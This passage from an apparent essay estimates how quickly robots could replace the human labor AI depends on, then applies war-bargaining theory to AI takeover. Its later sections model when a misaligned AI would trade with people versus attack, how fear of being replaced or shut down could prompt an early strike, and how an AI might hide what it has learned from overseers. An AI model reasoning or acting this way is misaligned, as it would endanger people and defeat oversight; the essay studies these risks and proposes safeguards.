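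Robot production has already passed 10,000 a year. The table starts from production of 50,000 in 2026 and shows how many years it would take to build each fleet, assuming one robot per worker and ignoring robots that wear out in the meantime. The first row uses a rough count of the people needed to keep existing chips running for a year, and the second also includes the people needed to replace worn-out chips.

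| Robots needed | Output doubles every 2 years | Every year | Every 6 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 1.7 million | 8.3 | 5.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 10 million | 13 | 7.6 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 100 million | 20 | 11 | 6.0 | 3.2 |

With annual doubling, the ten-millionth robot would appear in about 2033. Market forecasters expect slightly slower growth. IDC (2026) predicts that shipments will pass 510,000 by 2030, while annual doubling would give 800,000 that year.

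If specialized machines did 90% of the work, a million humanoids would be enough, and with annual doubling the humanoids would be ready after 4.3 years instead of 7.6. But if each specialized machine replaced five humanoids, 1.8 million specialized machines would also have to be built. That is a little over three years of industrial-robot installations at the 2024 rate.

But if Lee is right about the last one percent of each job, specialized machines could quite quickly reduce the number of people AI needs but still leave it dependent on those who remain.

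### Robots that wear out

Once a fleet stops growing, the number of replacements it needs each year is its size divided by the working life of a robot. For ten million robots:

| Working life | Replacements per year |
|---|---|
| 12 years (the assumption for industrial arms) | 0.8 million |
| 5 years | 2 million |
| 1 year | 10 million |
| 1 month | 120 million |
| 1 week | 520 million |

If robots lasted only a month, keeping the fleet from shrinking would require building more of them each year than the world's annual output of about 90 million cars and trucks. Tesla's line, at its full capacity of one million robots a year, could sustain five million robots if each lasted five years, but only about 83,000 if each lasted a month.

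A broken robot may be repairable. Lee describes a robot that goes back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has ground down, which a new motor would fix. The maintenance burden then depends on how much work each repair takes. If a robot works 100 hours between failures and another robot needs 10 hours to repair it, the fleet spends about a tenth of its time on repairs, which is tolerable. If a repair took more than 100 hours, the robots couldn't keep up with repairs even if they did nothing else.

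Robots would also have to be able to do the repairs. Replacing a worn finger joint is delicate work, and robots still struggle with much simpler jobs. In the example above, a fleet of ten million would generate about a million robots' worth of repair work, and people would have to do any of it that robots couldn't. AI might then depend on human mechanics long after it had stopped needing human miners.

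### Delivery robots and driverless taxis

Lee estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with all the abilities expected of a person to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. He bases this on the history of simpler machines.

In 2020, Lee thought Starship's sidewalk robots were about to be everywhere. The robots already worked well, but the fleet is still small. Starship said in October 2025 that it had more than 2,700 of them and planned to have over 12,000 by 2027.

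Waymo, the self-driving taxi company, has grown faster. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week by May 2024. Fortune reported in November 2026 that it was giving more than half a million a week, so the number of rides had doubled about every nine months since May 2024. But that same month, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure, and the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

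These cases may be too pessimistic about robots in a chip factory or a mine, which would rarely meet the public and would do more valuable work than delivering lunch. But repairing a pump is far harder than driving along a sidewalk, so the cases may also be too optimistic.

Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years allows for rapid growth in production. If manufacturers started at 50,000 robots a year and doubled output annually, they would produce 100 million in 11 years and a billion in just over 14, both within his range. He and Cotra therefore disagree less about how fast manufacturers could expand than about when they will have a robot worth mass-producing. Lee doesn't think today's humanoids qualify, so his 10 to 20 years haven't begun.

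### The argument for an industrial explosion

Carl Shulman and the research organization Forethought think AI-directed production could grow much faster than past industries did. Normally, an industry needs more workers as well as more machines to double its output. If robots can do the work and make more robots, the workforce grows along with the factories.

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman explains why computers haven't already caused explosive growth. Each doubling of the world's computing power has raised the computer industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling, because computers could do only a small share of the economy's tasks and the rest of the economy didn't keep up. But doubling the number of people roughly doubles output once they have enough equipment. He expects AI and robots that can replace people to affect output more like extra people would.

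He gives a similar answer to the objection that nobody could build factories and power stations a thousand times faster than today. Humanity has already increased its production more than a thousandfold since there were about ten million people with stone axes. A larger population can still build one power station for every 10,000 people because it has more people to build them, and the same would hold for robots.

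Forethought's 2025 essay *The Industrial Explosion* describes the likely stages of AI-driven industrial growth. AI would first direct human workers, which Forethought thinks could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and a fully automated industrial system using today's physical technology might copy itself about once a year. Better technology, eventually including microscopic machines, would make the copying much faster.

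If output doubled every year, a tenfold rise before the doubling began would save about 3.3 years. Only the last column of the table comes close to Shulman's suggestion that the machine economy could copy itself every few months. Forethought's first stage also depends on human labor, so AI would need many cooperative workers just when it was replacing them fastest.

American aircraft production in the Second World War is a precedent for doubling every year. It rose from about 6,000 aircraft in 1939 to about 86,000 in 1943, close to four doublings in four years, before growth slowed and production reached only about 96,000 in 1944. But the United States started with a large car industry to convert and an experienced workforce, and it had to keep up the pace for only half of the eight years that the robot buildup would need.

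Shulman seems right that a lack of workers needn't limit growth once robots can make robots. His argument applies less well to delays that more workers can't shorten, such as the months a wafer spends in a fab or the years it takes to open a mine. Some of these delays may be avoidable, but a doubling time of a few months would require avoiding nearly all of them. Cotra expects physical production to be automated soon after AI research is, which puts her closer to Shulman than to Lee on this question.

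### What could limit production

Bulk materials are unlikely to be a problem. Ten million robots weighing 60 kilograms each would contain about as much material as 400,000 cars, and Tesla alone delivered more cars than that in the third quarter of 2026. If each robot drew 500 watts around the clock, the fleet would need 5 gigawatts, a tenth of the power assumed for AI data centers in the rough count.

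Magnets for the motors could be a tighter limit. Common estimates put two to four kilograms of rare-earth magnets in each humanoid, and the world makes very roughly 250,000 tonnes of them a year, mostly in China. At three kilograms each, two million robots a year would use about 2% of that. Replacing ten million robots every week would take about six times the world's output, so a shortage of magnets could make it impossible to maintain a large fleet of robots that wear out quickly. Politics can also interrupt the supply. Musk said in April 2025 that Chinese export controls on magnets had affected Optimus.

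Precision parts seem to be the most serious limit now. Tesla's Optimus has about 10,000 parts, 易 reports, and production depends on whichever part is slowest to arrive. Musk has told investors that the robot has no existing supply chain, whereas the maker of an electric car could buy wheels and windshields from established firms. In January he warned that early production would be "agonizingly slow" (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout*). Lambert reports that Tesla is still changing the hand and doubts that its custom gears are reliable. The fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects but also survive constant wear, because they can't heal as skin does.

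Robots also need chips. If each used one large processor and a wafer yielded 100 working ones, ten million robots would take 100,000 wafers, under 1% of what TSMC can process in a year. These processors would be made on the same cutting-edge production lines as data center chips, but would use little of those lines' capacity.

None of these limits looks permanent, but new gear factories and magnet plants take years to build, and a company won't order a million gearboxes for a robot hand it expects to redesign soon. Frequent design changes may therefore delay mass production more than a shortage of any mineral.

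### What would change Cotra's and Lee's minds

Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch over the next two or three years. Cotra wants graphs of how robotic hands are improving and how many humanoids companies are making. Lee would follow the number of robots, their abilities, and especially their cost and ease of repair. He says a rapid rise in the number of robots would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't amazing.

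By that standard, the threefold growth expected for 2026 should already move Lee a little toward Cotra's view, but not far while most of the robots are dancing, greeting visitors or recording training data. Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots just to practice tasks, which would raise the production figures without replacing any workers. A count of robots in paid industrial jobs, with the hours each one runs between repairs, would be much more informative, but no one seems to publish it.

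Cotra and Lee disagree about specialized machines. Cotra would count any automation that takes over more of the work of producing AI as a warning sign, whatever the machine's shape. Lee treats humanoids as the warning sign because he expects specialized robots to keep needing people beside them. If fabs and power stations shed workers over the next few years while humanoid production stalled, Cotra would think her forecast was on track, and Lee would conclude that people were still essential.

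## Whether temporary dependence prevents a takeover or delays it

Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI will stop needing people, but both think it probably will. If AI systems and people expect this, they may act differently long before it happens. An AI system might cooperate while it needs human engineers and attack once it doesn't. People might try to shut it down while they still can, and it might attack early to prevent that.

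### Why an expected shift in power can cause a war

Political scientists have studied a similar problem between countries. War destroys things that both sides want, so both should usually prefer some settlement to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon asks why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one.

Suppose two sides, A and B, are dividing resources worth 1. If they fight, the war destroys a fraction d of the resources, and A wins the rest with probability p. A can expect p(1 − d) from war, and B can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). If each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the resources, each can expect 0.4. Any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than fighting.

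A deal to avoid war between people and AI can fail if power is about to shift. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, and AI has a 30% chance of winning today but will have an 80% chance once it no longer needs human engineers. If people fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the original value. If they wait, AI can later demand the 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 it would expect from war, which leaves them 0.36. Both sides would be better off with a permanent deal that gave people 0.6 and AI 0.4, since AI can expect only 0.24 from war today. But nothing would make AI keep that deal after it became stronger. People who foresee this, and care enough about the long run, do better to fight now.

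Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large the shift has to be. If both sides are patient and the rising side's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ, the other side will fight when

Δ(1 − d) > d

If war would destroy 20% of everything, the shift would have to be a rise of more than 25 percentage points. In the example, it was 50 points. If war would destroy half of everything, no shift could be large enough.

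Fearon argues that a declining side fights because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect an attack. In 1914, German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans, and Russia couldn't credibly promise not to. Fearon thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war but didn't cause the war by itself. People might similarly fear that a stronger AI would take most of the world's land and energy without having to fight for them.

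### People who can see their leverage running out

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein applies this theory to AI. He expects AI's power to grow quickly and sometimes in sudden jumps, which would give people a reason to attack early. An AI system that anticipated this might strike first.

AI's need for human know-how should strengthen people's position today, but each skill they teach an AI system weakens it. Powell discusses a similar problem in bargaining over territory such as the Golan Heights, where whoever holds the ground gains a military advantage. The two sides can avoid war through a series of small concessions if each one shifts power only slightly, but they may fight over a single piece of ground that would shift it a great deal, as a mountain pass might.

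A fab can stop if a single repair can't be made. Teaching an AI system the last few repairs it needs to keep a fab running could therefore change a great deal, while teaching it one more etching recipe would probably change little. This means the most dangerous period may come near the end of codifying tacit knowledge, when people have already given up most of their leverage.

People don't all act together, though, and a series of business decisions to replace AI systems may be more likely than a deliberate attack by humanity as a whole. Salib and Goldstein point out that a company gains a lot by replacing a partly misaligned AI system with one that shares more of the company's goals. Everyone else bears part of the risk that the old system will resist. An AI system could therefore have good reason to fear replacement even if no government planned to attack it.

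### Salib and Goldstein's repeated game

Salib and Goldstein don't think a contract could keep humans and AI systems from attacking each other. If an AI system broke the contract and won, no court would be left to enforce it. Courts could enforce small contracts, so they ask whether many small trades could make peace worth more than victory.

In their game, if one side attacks and the other doesn't, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other side gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Any attack ends the game. If both trade, each gets 3 and they play again. After 1,667 rounds of trade, each side has earned 5,001, more than it would have gained from a one-sided attack at the start.

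This calculation treats a payoff in the distant future as worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein remark that discounting future payoffs would generally just mean that trade needed more rounds to win. That is true only up to a point. If a payoff in the next round is worth δ times as much as the same payoff now, endless trade is worth

3 / (1 − δ)

This exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994.

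| Discount factor per round | Value of trading forever | Rounds needed to exceed 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlimited | 1,667 |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 | 1,824 |
| 0.9995 | 6,000 | 3,583 |
| 0.9994 | 5,000 | Never |
| 0.999 | 3,000 | Never |

The length of a round determines how demanding this requirement is. In the interview with Filan, Salib describes the two sides choosing between war and trade every day. With daily rounds, a discount factor of 0.9994 means payoffs lose about 20% of their value with each year of delay, and a patient AI system would probably discount them much less.

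But a system should also discount future trade if it might not last long enough to benefit. Suppose it puts the chance that its developer will replace it within a year at 50%, or about 0.19% a day. It can then expect only about 1,580 from trade, less than a third of what it would get from a successful attack. These figures show that a high risk of replacement could make even very profitable trade too weak a reason for peace. They don't show that a real system would attack, because Salib and Goldstein call their payoffs schematic.

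Fearon describes two gunslingers in a similar position. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to an open gunfight. Repeating the game doesn't help, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate in the next round. Salib and Goldstein's players avoid this problem only if they value future trade more than a successful attack. Even then, each has to trust the other to trade, because a player who expects an attack does better by attacking too.

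### Trading now and attacking later

The repeated game compares attacking now with trading forever, but an AI system could also trade for a while and attack later. The following extension of the game illustrates how temporary dependence might affect that choice. Its numbers aren't estimates of any real risk.

Suppose an attack would succeed and be worth 5,000 whenever the AI system made it. In each round, there is a chance q that the system loses its opportunity and gets nothing more, perhaps because its developer shuts it down. Leaving aside any other discounting, waiting one round and then attacking is better than attacking now if

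3 + (1 − q) × 5,000 > 5,000

or 3 > 5,000q, which means that q must be below 0.06%. If the risk stays below that, waiting another round always pays, and the system never attacks. If the risk is higher, the system attacks immediately.

Now suppose the system still needs human know-how. An attack today is worth only 2,000, because the system would lose skills it needs to make chips. Codification raises this value by 2 each round, until it reaches 5,000 after 1,500 rounds. During that time, each round of waiting brings the system 3 from trade and adds 2 to the value of a later attack. At first, waiting is the better choice as long as the risk is below about 0.25% a round. Once codification is complete, the limit falls to 0.06%.

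| Chance of losing the opportunity each round | AI that never needs people | AI that needs people for 1,500 rounds | AI that always needs people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Keeps trading | Keeps trading | Keeps trading |
| 0.08% | Attacks now | Attacks after 1,500 rounds | Keeps trading |
| 0.2% | Attacks now | Attacks after about 250 rounds | Attacks now |
| 0.3% | Attacks now | Attacks now | Attacks now |

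(In the last column, an attack is always worth 2,000.)

At a risk of 0.08%, permanent dependence prevents an attack, while temporary dependence delays it by 1,500 rounds, or about four years if each round is a day. Until the delay ended, the AI system would seem equally peaceful in both cases to the people trading with it.

At 0.2%, the system that expects to become independent waits longer than the one that will always need people, because it would gain more by attacking later. Its patience is therefore poor evidence that it wants lasting peace. At 0.3%, fear of losing everything outweighs the benefits of waiting, and the system attacks while it still depends on people. It gets only 2,000, and people lose everything. Such an attack could happen even though the system would have preferred several more years of peace if it had trusted people not to replace it.

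The illustration doesn't account for people becoming less useful. If codification also reduced the gain from trade, from 3 to 1, the final limit would fall from 0.06% to 0.02%. So even a system that faced little risk of replacement might eventually attack, unless comparative advantage kept trade valuable.

### When neither side knows what AI can do

An AI system might not know whether it could run a fab without people. Suppose it thinks an attack has a 50% chance of being worth 5,000 and a 50% chance of leaving it with nothing because its chips would fail. Attacking now is worth 2,500 on average. If the system could find out whether it could run the fab alone by working there for another 100 rounds, it would earn 300 from trade in that time and still have a 50% chance of gaining 5,000 from an attack. If we ignore the risk that it is replaced in the meantime, it should wait, because waiting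 is worth 2,800 on average, plus any gains from further trade if it learns that it still needs people.

This kind of restraint could last a long time, because nobody can fully test unwritten know-how without using it. But it depends on the system accounting for the chance that it is wrong. An overconfident system could attack and do people enormous harm, then fail to keep the fabs running and eventually shut down.

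Uncertainty about AI's abilities can also prevent a settlement. Suppose people think AI has a 30% chance of winning a war, while AI thinks its chance is 80%. If war would destroy 20% of resources, people will want at least 56% of the total and AI at least 64%. Those shares add up to 120%, so no deal can satisfy both.

Goldstein thinks disagreements like this are especially likely between people and AI, because they have never fought each other and test scores don't measure either side's chance of winning. He also expects some people to see no need to bargain with AI because they assume it will always be docile.

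Talking may not resolve a disagreement between an AI system and people over how much it still needs them. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at about 50%. According to Fearon, Japan couldn't have corrected Russia's mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe its claims and explaining its war plans could have ruined the plans. An AI system would have similar reasons to hide how much it had learned, especially if people were likely to shut it down once they knew. Engineers might exaggerate how much it still needed them.

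### Giving an AI system something to lose

People could use the period of dependence to make peace more attractive to AI. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts and own property before any of them is dangerous. They argue that this would be a convincing signal of people's willingness to cooperate, because people could otherwise keep everything that weak systems produce. An AI system that expects people to cooperate has less reason to attack first.

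Owning property could also reduce an AI system's fear of replacement. In the illustration, suppose a system kept assets worth 2,000 after losing its opportunity to attack, perhaps computing time it could use for its own goals. The system facing a 0.08% risk would then keep trading indefinitely instead of attacking after 1,500 rounds. A system facing a 0.2% risk would wait about 1,250 rounds before attacking instead of 250.

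AI would have to believe that people would honor the arrangement. Salib and Goldstein doubt that a right not to be deleted would be credible on its own, because people lose whatever such a right gives to AI. Even a credible right might not work. In their game without trade, AI needs a payoff of more than 1,000 to prefer obeying to fighting, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting AI to leaving it alone. If a successful attack on AI is worth 3,999 to people instead of 5,000, there isn't enough to give both sides what they need. Trade makes promises easier to keep, because people who break them lose future business.

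AI systems could use their property to buy influence or weapons, so Salib and Goldstein would forbid such purchases and require AI systems to report how they use computing power. They would base penalties on how much a violation helped a system gain power, since the violation might not have harmed anyone yet. A threatened fine means little to a system that already expects people to delete it, but more to one that owns property.

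Salib and Goldstein concede that rights might only delay a conflict, and that an AI system could use the delay to plan a more effective attack. They also say that people would probably revoke the rights after a frightening incident. This makes granting rights early less risky, but it also makes the rights less reassuring to AI systems, because one system could lose them over something another did.

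### Keeping some work in human hands

People could also prolong AI's dependence, for example by banning AI from improving at certain tasks, as Salib and Goldstein suggest. To preserve the tacit-knowledge deterrent, the ban would have to cover skills that AI needs and few people have, such as repairing the most advanced lithography machines. It would also have to cover records of the work, since a system could learn from those without anyone teaching it.

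Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that people would lose some of the benefits of trade under such limits. Chips would probably be more expensive, and a country that imposed a ban alone could fall behind its rivals. Even a ban that worked wouldn't stop an AI system that could force the specialists to keep working.

Slowing codification could also hasten an attack. In the illustration, suppose a ban cut the growth in an attack's value from 2 to 0.5 per round. A system facing a 0.08% risk of losing its opportunity would attack after 4,750 rounds instead of 1,500. But one facing a 0.2% risk would attack immediately instead of after 250 rounds, because it would have less to gain by waiting. If this second system could count on keeping assets worth 2,000, the ban would extend its wait from 1,250 rounds to 3,500. It may therefore be safer to reduce AI's fear of replacement before restricting what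 it learns.

An AI system might accept some restrictions voluntarily. Fearon notes that a rising country can have a reason to limit its own strength, since this may avert a preventive attack. Goldstein recommends limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, but warns that AI's right to improve itself would be hard to bargain over, because any compromise would shift power. How a ban ended would matter too. If a country kept essential skills from AI for ten years and then released them all at once, it could create the kind of sudden shift in power that makes bargaining fail.

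Better information about what AI has learned might help prevent such a shift. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes the political scientists Debs and Monteiro's argument that preventive war requires uncertainty. If everyone can see a country building up its forces, its rivals can deter it before the new forces are ready. Governments could similarly require chipmakers to report which repairs AI systems can do without human help, and announce in advance the point at which further automation must stop. This would work only if governments were willing to enforce the limit against companies that profited from breaking it.

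The most important thing to report would be whether AI could keep a fab running after its staff left. The surest test would be to send the staff home for several months and let the AI system try. This would also give the system the practice it lacked.
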